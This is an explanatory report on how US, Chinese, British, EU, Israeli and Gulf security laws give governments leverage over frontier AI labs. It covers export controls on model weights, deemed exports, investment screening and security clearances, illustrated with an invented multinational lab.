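# How Host Countries' Security Laws Give States Leverage over Frontier AI Labs

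## Which states can make claims on a lab that works in several countries

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability. These labs often hire researchers in one country, raise money in another and run computers in a third. A host country is any state where a lab has its headquarters, staff, owners or computers. The state's security laws give it some power over the part of the company within its reach. Governments have begun to use these powers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two models made by Anthropic, the San Francisco lab that develops Claude, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. China has reversed the sale of the AI company Manus.

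Leverage is a state's ability to change what a lab does by granting, refusing or threatening something the lab needs. It differs from legal power because a state can hold a power for decades without using it, and a lab may give in to a threat that would fail in court.

### What a lab holds

The most portable asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, and the lab cannot switch that copy off. Copying leaves the original in place, so a lab may not notice a theft. According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its weights are high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and no government can recall copies once they are abroad.

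Unpublished research knowledge includes training methods, source code, choices of data and knowledge of what failed. It is harder to take in full because much of it exists only in the staff's memory. It is also hard to contain, because colleagues share it in conversation.

That makes the people themselves an asset. A researcher who changes employer or country takes know-how along and can produce more of it, so states compete to attract researchers as well as to keep them. China recruits abroad through programmes such as Qiming, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article on foreign staff at American labs.

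### The instruments

An export control is a law requiring permission before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. It usually issues general rules, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter.

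US export law also applies inside the United States. It treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on US soil as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a conversation can be a release, and so can a look at a screen that reveals controlled source code. The bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs*, guidance from before 2013, justify the rule on the grounds that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory. According to the same guidance, the regulations do not govern hiring, but a company may need a licence before it shows controlled technology to a foreign employee. Companies manage this with a technology control plan, which sets out in writing which employees may have access to controlled technology and under what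 safeguards.

Investment screening lets a government review foreign purchases or stakes and attach conditions to a deal, block it or reverse it. The American reviewer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury Secretary. It examines deals that could give a foreigner control of a US business, and some smaller stakes in companies that work on critical technologies (Congressional Research Service, *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, 2026). It can recommend that the president block or unwind an investment (Latham & Watkins, *CFIUS Booklet Key Questions Answered 2025*, 2025). The president may act only with "credible evidence" of a threat to national security, and only where no other law applies (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

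A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. A facility clearance is the same decision about a company site. To qualify for one under the US federal regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company must exist under American law, be located in the United States and have a real need for the information. It cannot apply on its own behalf, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The government must also determine that foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) does not disqualify the company from classified work. The US government can exclude a company from defence work more directly by designating it a supply-chain risk, which is a finding that the supplier endangers national security.

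Careers that span industry and military or intelligence service are the least formal of these instruments. An officer who joins a lab brings contacts, habits of secrecy and perhaps a current clearance. A lab employee who serves as a reservist still owes duties to the state. Israel, which conscripts many of its citizens and sends some of the most technically able to intelligence units, has such ties throughout its technology industry. This influence is seldom documented, and it can run both ways, since a former officer may also help the lab get a hearing at the ministry.

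### Obtaining, denying, vetoing and keeping

States use these instruments for different purposes. A state may want access for its own agencies, so that they can run a model or learn how the lab built it. It may want to deny access to others, or to be able to veto a sale, an investment or a move abroad. It may also want to keep people and knowledge inside its borders, in the extreme case with an exit ban, which forbids a person to leave the country.

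A state that is strong in one of these powers is not necessarily strong in the others. The United States has wide powers to deny access, because so much of the technology is American, but its power to obtain access is less certain. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement under which labs could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. S&P Global reported that Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel a lab to take part. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Kessler was using the power to deny access as a way to obtain it. A lab that cannot afford weeks without customers has less reason to care whether a court would accept that use.

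A Gulf state with a large data centre is in nearly the opposite position. It cannot stop a Californian company from selling a model to anyone, but it controls the site where the machines stand. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment published a survey of American views on AI exports. Those who favoured tight control argued that physical access would make it easier for a host government to steal weights and research insights, and that such a government might even seize a data centre if it thought a breakthrough was near. They pointed to Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and to Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. The Twitter case is the closer parallel, though it involved user information rather than the company's core technology. A Gulf government that hosts a data centre would have an opportunity to take weights, but none of this is evidence that one has done so.

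China has the most leverage over people and companies within its territory. It has restricted the travel of some AI researchers, but such restrictions would not affect a researcher already settled in London.

### An invented lab

Suppose a lab called Tamarack is, like Anthropic, a Delaware corporation with headquarters in California. It has research offices in London and Tel Aviv, and it runs a data centre in a Gulf state whose sovereign wealth fund owns part of the lab. One of its senior researchers is a Chinese citizen who works in California on a temporary visa.

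Tamarack's obligations depend heavily on her legal status. Under the Commerce Department's rules, showing her controlled source code counts as exporting it to China. Licence exceptions cover nationals of some partner countries, but Just Security found none comparable for Chinese nationals, so Tamarack would have to apply for a licence specifically for her and keep her away from the controlled work while it waited. A green card would remove the problem, because the rules exempt permanent residents. If she instead became a permanent resident of Britain, the release would count as an export to the United Kingdom, because the Bureau of Industry and Security goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The separate rules on arms exports, known as ITAR, are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that they count every country where a foreign person has ever held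 citizenship, and the government's policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

Moving her to London would not put her beyond American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over American-origin items wherever they are, and if the London office shared controlled technology with her, that would count as a "deemed reexport" to China. One exemption can apply if she has a security clearance from the British government, so her access under American rules could depend on a British vetting decision. She must also be a permanent employee, and the office must have permission to hold the technology, share it only within permitted territory and have working safeguards against its diversion.

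A method that Tamarack's Tel Aviv staff devise without American technology begins outside US export law, though Israeli law may cover it. Once they send it to California, it falls under the American rules, which cover every item in the United States unless an exclusion applies, as it does for published research. The rules can also apply to the method in Tel Aviv if the staff mix in enough controlled American technology. For most destinations, the threshold is 25 percent of the value of the result. Tamarack could then owe duties to both governments, and under the American regulations, obeying one country's law does not excuse a breach of the other's.

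The Gulf fund's shares matter most if Tamarack wants classified work in Washington. Under the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, officials ask whether a foreign investor could direct the company in a way that exposes classified information or harms a classified contract. Power that the investor has never used still counts, and ownership by a foreign government is one of the factors they weigh. The remedy depends on the size of the stake:

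- If the fund has no right to a board seat, a formal board resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough.
- If it has a seat but no control, the company can sign a security control agreement and put at least one cleared American on the board as an outside director.
- If it effectively controls the company, it may have to hand its votes to cleared US citizens under a proxy agreement or a voting trust.

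The rules on who elects a lab's board can matter as much as the number of shares an investor holds. At Anthropic, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust of financially disinterested trustees generally elects a majority of the directors, which would make it hard for a foreign shareholder to gain control by buying stock.

The fund's money gives two governments some leverage over Tamarack. The Gulf state can threaten to withhold further investment, and the United States can limit what the fund may do as a condition of approval. A facility clearance would not help the Chinese researcher either. The eCFR's *Determination of eligibility for access to classified information for contractor employees* allows non-citizens to see classified material only in rare cases of urgent need, and never at the top-secret level.

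The table lists the main claims on Tamarack. Several rest on more than one tie, and a claim may fail on the facts even where the tie exists.

| State | Legal tie | What it could claim | Where the claim weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Place of incorporation; headquarters; origin of the technology | Licences for sharing controlled technology abroad or with foreign staff; review of the Gulf stake; control over classified work | Its power to demand early access to a model is in doubt |
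| United Kingdom | Location of the London office and its staff | Review of a purchase of the British business; licences for listed knowledge leaving Britain; clearances for staff there | Weights and decisions that stay in California |
| Israel | Location of the Tel Aviv office; nationality of its staff | Licences for listed knowledge developed there; reserve duty | Research done at the other offices |
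| Gulf state | Location of the data centre; ownership of shares | Physical access to the machines; an investor's contractual rights; refusal of further money | American licences may limit which chips and models arrive |
| China | Nationality of the researcher | Demands on her as a citizen; an exit ban if she visits | No direct hold on Tamarack, and little on her while she stays away |

If the researcher had developed a method at a Chinese company and brought it with her when she left, China could base a claim on the method's origin as well as on her nationality.

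### What each kind of evidence can show

Statutes and regulations show what a state may do, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so. For example, an item that is "subject to" the American export regulations is only one the bureau has authority over, and many such items need no licence. Enforcement cases show a power in use and sometimes what the company lost. But the public record probably overrepresents disputes that were not settled informally, because there is no case to record when a lab quietly drops a hire after a call from a ministry.

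Contracts between labs and governments show the agreed terms, such as what a government may do with a model and who may cancel, but not what either side gave up to get those terms.

Workforce data indicate how many people a given rule might affect. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that as of July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Just Security, which cites the figure, adds that the labs publish no numbers of their own. The estimate overstates the reach of the deemed-export rule because it includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad, all of whom are exempt.

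None of this is enough by itself to establish influence, which depends on what the lab would otherwise have done. Suppose Tamarack closed its Tel Aviv office a month after a warning from Washington. The regulations would show that Washington could have restricted the office's work, and the staff list would show who lost their jobs. But the company might have been planning to close the office anyway. Only its internal papers or testimony from the people who made the decision could show whether the warning caused the closure.

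## Export control law as applied to model weights and research knowledge

The United States added AI model weights to its export control list in January 2025, then stopped enforcing the entry two days before companies had to comply. China proposed its own AI entries in October 2026. The European, British and Israeli lists have no entry for weights, although all three systems control transfers of listed know-how abroad. States therefore get much of their current power over a frontier lab's exports from general rules written with other technologies in mind.

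### How the American rules work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to list sensitive items, require licences to export them and punish unlicensed exports. These powers also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. The act exempts the department from most of the usual procedure for federal rules, so its Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a control without first inviting public comment.

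An exporter first classifies the item. Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a code, and the exporter can work out which code applies or ask for a ruling. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation on classification requests, an item that no entry describes is "EAR99". The regulations still apply to it, but the exporter usually needs a licence only for an embargoed country, a blacklisted recipient or a forbidden use such as a weapons programme. The entry for a listed item gives the reason for the control, which determines the countries for which the exporter needs a licence. Unless an exception removes the requirement, the exporter must apply to the Department of Commerce, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A company can owe civil penalties for an unlicensed export made by mistake, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

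The regulations treat research knowledge as "technology", which they define as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Commerce controls know-how for designing advanced AI chips because it controls the chips. It has no comparable entry for general methods of training language models, so most of a frontier lab's unpublished research is probably EAR99, however valuable. An entry from January 2020 covered one kind of neural-network software, but only for analysing satellite images and similar mapping data.

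This gap limits the deemed-export rule, because a release to a foreign national needs a licence only if sending the same item to that person's country would need one. The rule also does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program. At Tamarack, the imaginary Californian lab, the Chinese researcher could therefore study most of the training methods without a licence. But she would need one to see the design of an advanced chip that Tamarack was developing with a supplier.

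The regulations do not cover published material that anyone may obtain and pass on. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning work whose results the researchers intend to publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. University groups can usually rely on this exclusion, but a lab that keeps its results secret for commercial reasons cannot.

Under another exclusion, sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the company encrypts it end to end to an approved standard and does not deliberately store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. A lab could keep a backup of its weights in a foreign data centre on those terms. The exclusion would not cover running the model there if the machines had to decrypt the weights first, as they ordinarily do.

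The bureau can use an "is informed" letter to control an item that is not on the list if there is an unacceptable risk that it will be put to a prohibited use, such as a military one. An official may give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. In August 2022, the bureau used such letters to restrict Nvidia's and AMD's sales of their most powerful AI chips to China, about six weeks before it published a general rule. A letter requires no public notice, which makes it the quickest instrument Commerce has against a single lab. But it can require a licence only for something the law already treats as an export, a reexport or a transfer.

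The State Department regulates arms exports separately under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). ITAR covers the items on the US Munitions List, the technical data needed to make or operate them, and "defense services", which include helping a foreigner to design or use a weapon. A general-purpose model is not on the list. But a lab that adapted one to guide missiles for a foreign army would probably need State Department approval, even if it used only public information.

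### Classification 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. The framework created classification 4E091 for model weights that the developer has not published. The bureau argued for controlling weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a developer's safeguards.

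The entry applied to models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. The bureau treated the amount of computation as a rough measure of capability and promised to consider better ones if they appeared. Under its counting method, a basic network with N parameters performs about 2N operations on each piece of training data, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4N more, so training on D pieces of data takes about 6 × N × D operations. For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

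The table applies the formula to four invented closed models, each trained on 2×10^13 tokens.

| Model | Training operations | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 parameters, all active | 1.2×10^26 | Yes |
| 3×10^11 parameters, all active | 3.6×10^25 | No |
| 3×10^11 parameters, trained largely on text that the first model generated | At least 1.56×10^26 | Yes |
| 10^12 parameters, of which 5×10^10 are active for each token | 6×10^24 | No |

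The third model is above the threshold because of a rule on synthetic data. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations use unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer must add the operations used to generate that data to the count. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations used to train it. Without this rule, a lab could have trained a small model to imitate a large one and exported the copy freely. The fourth model is below the threshold because the count covers only operations performed, and many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so they can be very capable and still fall well below 10^26 operations.

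Fine-tuning and other later training also count toward the total, so a model could start below the threshold and cross it months later.

The bureau exempted open-weight models because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained above the threshold. A developer could also train an open model further and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within set limits. A second exemption covered any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open one. There is little reason to steal such a model when stronger weights are publicly available. This exemption made the American control depend on what other developers released, including Chinese ones, because each stronger open model would have exempted more closed models.

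The rule also applied to weights made abroad. If a developer trained a covered model in a foreign data centre on chips subject to American export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security claimed authority over the weights anywhere in the world. Compressing or fine-tuning the model later on other chips would not have removed that authority. A Gulf company that trained a model on American chips could have needed permission from Washington to send its own weights to a customer.

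Exports to every destination required a licence in principle, but an exception covered the United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Israel, the Gulf states and several EU members, including Poland, were not on the list. Commerce would presumptively refuse a licence for recipients based outside the listed countries. A company's headquarters counted as well as the location of its servers, so Tamarack, as an American company, could have sent weights to its own office in Tel Aviv or its own servers in the Gulf, while an Israeli lab in Tel Aviv would have had to overcome the presumption of refusal.

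Tamarack would also have had to meet security conditions at those sites. The rule, archived in AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required it to store the weights on dedicated devices and monitor how much data could leave through each connection. Any connection fast enough to leak the whole model within six months had to run through a narrow, reviewed interface. For a model of 10^12 parameters stored at two bytes each, the threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

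The letter E in the code marks the weights as technology rather than software, so sharing them with foreign staff fell under the deemed-export rule, which covers all controlled technology. The bureau then exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a listed partner country. Tamarack's Chinese researcher could therefore have worked with the weights, provided that she met the definition of a permanent employee. But the conditions for sites abroad barred operators from giving unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of China or another country of concern.

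### The withdrawal, and what remains in the code

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something simpler. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) noted that Commerce gave no date for the replacement, saying only that it would publish one "in the future".

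A press release does not amend the Code of Federal Regulations. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) recorded that Commerce sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The government's regulatory agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the 2025 rule but did not specify whether they included the entry for weights.

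Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO answered that the planned rescission was not yet a final action that Congress could review, and that the 2025 rule "remains codified". But the instruction not to enforce the 2025 rule did count as a rule, and Commerce had not submitted it. Another firm, Miller & Chevalier, found in its mid-2026 review that the 2025 rule was still in the code and that Commerce was still not enforcing it.

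Classification 4E091 is therefore still law but is not enforced. AGORA labels the whole rule defunct, which is accurate as a description of enforcement. A later administration could start enforcing the entry without writing a new one, although it would struggle to punish companies for exports made while officials were under orders not to enforce it. The possibility of later enforcement gives a lab planning where to store its weights over several years a reason to keep records and avoid risky sites now. Older chip controls still apply, and Miller & Chevalier note that the bureau reminded exporters of this in May 2026.

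### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Most customers never receive a model's weights. They send requests to the lab's servers and get answers back through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. Nonetheless, the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's two models required a licence to export them to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

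Earlier Commerce advice points against treating a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. In a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, the bureau concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was a service and was not itself subject to the regulations, because the provider did not ship any goods, software or technology to the customer. A customer who sent controlled data abroad was normally the exporter. On that reasoning, a foreigner who uses a hosted model benefits from the weights without receiving them.

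In the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security likewise wrote that it was imposing no new restrictions on APIs, and it presented them as the way for foreign users to benefit from models whose weights stayed in secure locations. Congress has also treated remote access as a gap in the law. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the Export Control Reform Act to the use of controlled items over a network.

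Defenders of a broader reading can answer that the 2009 opinion concerned a different service. Customers who rent a bare computer bring their own software, while a frontier lab's customers receive the model's output, which crosses the border as information. An adversary may also need only that output, in which case controlling the weights but not hosted use protects very little. The 2025 rule also left this question open. In its conditions for foreign data centres, the bureau allowed API access but anticipated a ban if the government ever placed equivalent limits on computers in the United States. That wording suggests that the bureau was making a policy choice, not conceding that it lacked the power to restrict access.

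The Export Control Reform Act also gives Commerce a narrower power to restrict what Americans do in support of certain foreign activities, including weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, even when no controlled item changes hands. Commerce could use it to stop a lab from serving a foreign intelligence agency, but extending it to all ordinary foreign subscribers, such as students, would be much harder.

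The text alone favors the argument that ordinary hosted use is not an export of the weights, since the definition of an export concerns the transmission of an item, and the weights stay on the server. But the uncertainty gives the government leverage, because a lab that relies on this argument takes a considerable risk. It may face penalties if a court disagrees, and the act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual form of judicial review for federal agencies.

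### Whether weights are protected speech

A lab might also argue that a licence requirement for weights violates the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedents are the encryption cases of the 1990s, when the government required licences for exporting encryption software, including software posted on the internet.

As a graduate student in mathematics, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that source code was expressive because programmers use it to communicate ideas. It struck down the export licensing scheme as a prior restraint, a rule that requires speakers to get official permission before they speak. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it is not a binding precedent. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January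 2000, before the full court ruled.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more lasting ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the case back for a lower court to weigh that protection against national security. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial court had upheld export controls on a disk of encryption code, although the government allowed the export of a book containing the same code. The judge reasoned that the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it.

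Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code. People write and read source code, but weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can read an idea from them directly. A court could therefore see them as closer to a machine than to a text. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld a judge's ban on distributing it because of what it did. The opposing argument is that researchers publish weights to share results, and that other researchers study, test and build on them. Developers also make deliberate choices about what a model will say, which resembles an editor's work.

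In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt judicial review and a burden of proof on the censor. Current export law fits poorly with these requirements. In the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, the court criticised the encryption rules for giving officials wide discretion without firm time limits or judicial review, and the Export Control Reform Act still shields licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review.

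The 2025 rule did not cover open weights, so it avoided the situation in which the constitutional argument is strongest. Unlike a lab that wants to send a secret file to one foreign customer, a lab that wants to publish a model to the world is in a position somewhat like Bernstein's.

### Whether a model's answers can be controlled data

Some of a hosted model's answers may be exports even if access to the model is not. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers such answers. The arms regulations and the Commerce rules define controlled information by its content, so a working design for a missile guidance system has the same status whether an engineer or a model produced it.

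The article draws on tests by the Law Reform Institute. The institute, helped by an expert on the arms regulations, asked public models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to bypass their safeguards. In at least one category of weapon, every model produced information that the testers thought the arms regulations would probably control. The tests were a proof of concept, and nobody built anything from the answers to check them. This also weakens the legal claim, because an inaccurate design may not be information that anyone could use to make the weapon.

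Export controls exclude public information, and models learn mostly from public text. Just Security argues that a model's output may still be controlled, because the model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no one has published. An answer to one user is not a publication, because the public at large never sees it. The arms regulations recognise only certain channels as public, such as bookshops and libraries, so material freely available online may satisfy Commerce's test but fail the State Department's.

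The article identifies the lab as the likely exporter because it decides who may use the model and what safeguards apply. A lab could be liable even if the user tricked the model, because civil liability does not depend on intent. Yet the lab cannot realistically check each answer. Deciding whether a technical document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can falsify. Refusing every question that touches a controlled field would make the model much less useful to engineers and students. It might also send customers to foreign models without such limits.

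The same problem arises inside a lab, where foreign employees may use unreleased models that are more capable and have fewer safeguards. The deemed-export rule could apply to a model's answer to such an employee even though it does not apply to the method used to train the model.

Neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had given authoritative guidance on model outputs when the article appeared. If the article's reading of the law is correct, any lab with a capable public model may already be breaking export law without knowing it. Officials could then choose which labs to pursue, and those on bad terms with the government would be most at risk.

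### China's export control law and the October 2026 draft

One of China's two relevant systems is the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, which covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, including related technical data. It applies when a controlled item leaves China or when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides one to a foreigner. As worded, it could cover a Chinese researcher who passes controlled data to an employer in California. The government can place temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years at a time, and it can retaliate against countries that it accuses of abusing their own export controls.

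The second system is older and matters more for AI. Under its foreign trade rules, China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Technologies outside the catalogue need only a registered contract. For a restricted technology, the exporter must get preliminary approval before serious negotiations begin and a licence after signing the contract. "Export" includes transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, so a sale of shares or a joint research project can count if it transfers technology. In August 2020 the government added algorithms that recommend content based on user data to the catalogue. The change came while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, and gave Beijing a say in whether the sale could include the app's recommendation system.

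On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that 23 of them concern AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26.

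The proposed bans cover core technologies of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and some designs for stacked AI chips. They also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, if the agents serve critical information infrastructure, defence or central government functions. These bans are narrower than a general control on frontier models because they depend on the data used to train a model or the institution it serves, whereas the American threshold of 10^26 operations depended on neither.

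The draft's licensing rules affect more of ordinary business. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. The draft excludes access through websites, apps and APIs, which EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes as a line between transferring technology and providing access to it. A Chinese company could therefore need a licence to install such a model on servers in Singapore, but might not need one to serve Singaporean customers from servers in China. The draft would explicitly settle the question of remote access in the companies' favour, whereas Washington had left it open to argument.

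Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and AsiaOne adds that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A lab could apparently keep distributing weights it had already published, but it might need approval, through the simplified process, before releasing the weights of a new model that contained restricted technology. For labs that built their foreign reputation on open models, how officials handle these requests could matter more than the formal bans.

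The ministries began requiring information from companies before finalising the catalogue, which was still a draft at the end of October. A separate rule that took effect on the day of the announcement requires advance registration of some transfers, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). Registration is less restrictive than licensing, but it lets officials learn who plans to send what abroad and intervene before the technology leaves.

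The Chinese government presented the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports. The government also said that most AI technology would remain free to export. Even if both statements are true, terms such as "core technologies" and "sensitive data" give officials considerable discretion over which companies the rules affect.

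### The European Union, Britain and Israel

Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, exports include sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the Union, making it available to them electronically, and reading controlled technology aloud to them over the telephone. Giving an engineer in Dubai permission to open a file of controlled data on a server in Paris can therefore be an export. But the EU's common control list, as revised in November 2025, has no entry for AI model weights, so sending the weights of an ordinary language model from Paris to Dubai normally needs no licence.

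National authorities issue the licences. They can also require one for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo, much like an American "is informed" letter. A member state can also adopt its own controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security, so France could in principle control a French lab's weights without waiting for the other 26 governments.

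Britain's Export Control Order of 2008 covers electronic transfers of listed software and technology to recipients abroad, but the list has no entry for model weights. In 2022 the government extended its controls on military end uses to China. An exporter can now need a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, or officials tell it, that the item is for certain Chinese military purposes. Under this control, a British lab probably wouldn't need a licence to supply a model to a Chinese hospital, but could need one to supply a Chinese weapons institute.

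Neither Britain nor the EU has a general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. Under British law, a lab in London can usually show controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office without an export licence, unless it knows or suspects that the technology is for weapons of mass destruction abroad. The EU's rule on technical assistance to temporary foreign visitors applies only where the assistance is for a weapons-related or military use.

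Israel splits export licensing between two ministries. Under the Defense Export Control Law of 2007, the Ministry of Defense licenses defence equipment, services and know-how, including know-how passed on orally or electronically. A company generally needs one licence to market them to a foreign customer and another to export them. The Ministry of Economy handles dual-use items for civilian customers. Israel's control lists have no entry for the weights of general-purpose models. However, a model that a Tel Aviv team adapts for military intelligence could come under the defence law, and the team might then need a licence before marketing it abroad.

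The European and British lists are similar partly because both draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, including the United States and Russia, that agrees on common controls. Israel is not a member but has adopted the group's dual-use list. Because the group decides by consensus, any one member can block a new entry for model weights, so governments that want such a control soon are more likely to act alone or with a few allies. A lab with offices in several countries would then have to comply with rules that define controlled weights differently.

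## Investment screening, compelled access and secrecy law

A foreign investor can obtain a lab's weights and research by buying the company, even if no files are sent abroad. Governments screen foreign investment to control such purchases. Other laws let them compel a company to assist them or keep information secret, whoever owns it. Governments have openly used investment screening against technology companies, but very few cases of them compelling AI labs are publicly known.

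### American screening, inward and outward

CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment, draws its authority from the Defense Production Act of 1950. Its power over minority stakes dates from 2018 and, as Kenneth Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal*, covers companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review such a stake if it brings a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology. If Tamarack, the imaginary Californian lab, is in one of those categories, a Gulf fund with 3 percent of its shares and an observer on its board could face a review that a passive investor with 6 percent would avoid.

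Most filings are voluntary. An investor must file at least 30 days before closing if a foreign government holds 49 percent or more of the investor and the investor is taking 25 percent or more of a sensitive company. With some exceptions, it must also file if the company develops critical technology that would need a licence to be exported to the investor. The second rule makes the unenforced export-control entry for model weights relevant to investment law, so a cautious investor in a closed frontier lab may file even if its lawyers doubt that it must.

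The committee can open a case on a completed deal at any time unless it has already cleared the deal. In August 2020 the president ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business because of an acquisition ByteDance had made almost three years earlier. Courts cannot review the president's decision, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) an appeals court held that a company must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that the Treasury revised its rules on enforcement and penalties in November 2024. The revision raised the maximum fine for many violations from $250,000 to $5 million.

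The Treasury is designing a Known Investor Program, which would collect information on selected foreign investors in advance to speed up reviews of their later filings. Its February notice in the Federal Register (2026) makes an investor's independence from foreign adversaries a central part of the assessment. A Gulf fund that wanted faster reviews would have a reason to reduce its Chinese ties even before proposing a deal.

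The United States also restricts outbound investment. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the export-control entry for model weights. The limit is 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data. The rules also ban investment in systems intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, regardless of training compute. For other systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, the investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days after the deal.

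These rules cover new ventures as well as purchases, so they would stop Tamarack from opening a Beijing subsidiary to train frontier models. There is ordinarily no approval stage, so the investor must judge for itself whether a deal is lawful, and it risks a penalty or forced sale if it is wrong. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into statute and directed the Treasury to extend it beyond China.

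### Britain's power over companies and assets

Britain's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* took effect in January 2022. An acquirer must notify the government before its shares or votes in a company pass 25, 50 or 75 percent, if the company works in Britain in one of 17 listed fields, including AI. Without approval, the acquisition is void. Ministers can also call in for review a smaller stake that lets the holder materially influence a company's policy, though the holder has no duty to notify the government of it.

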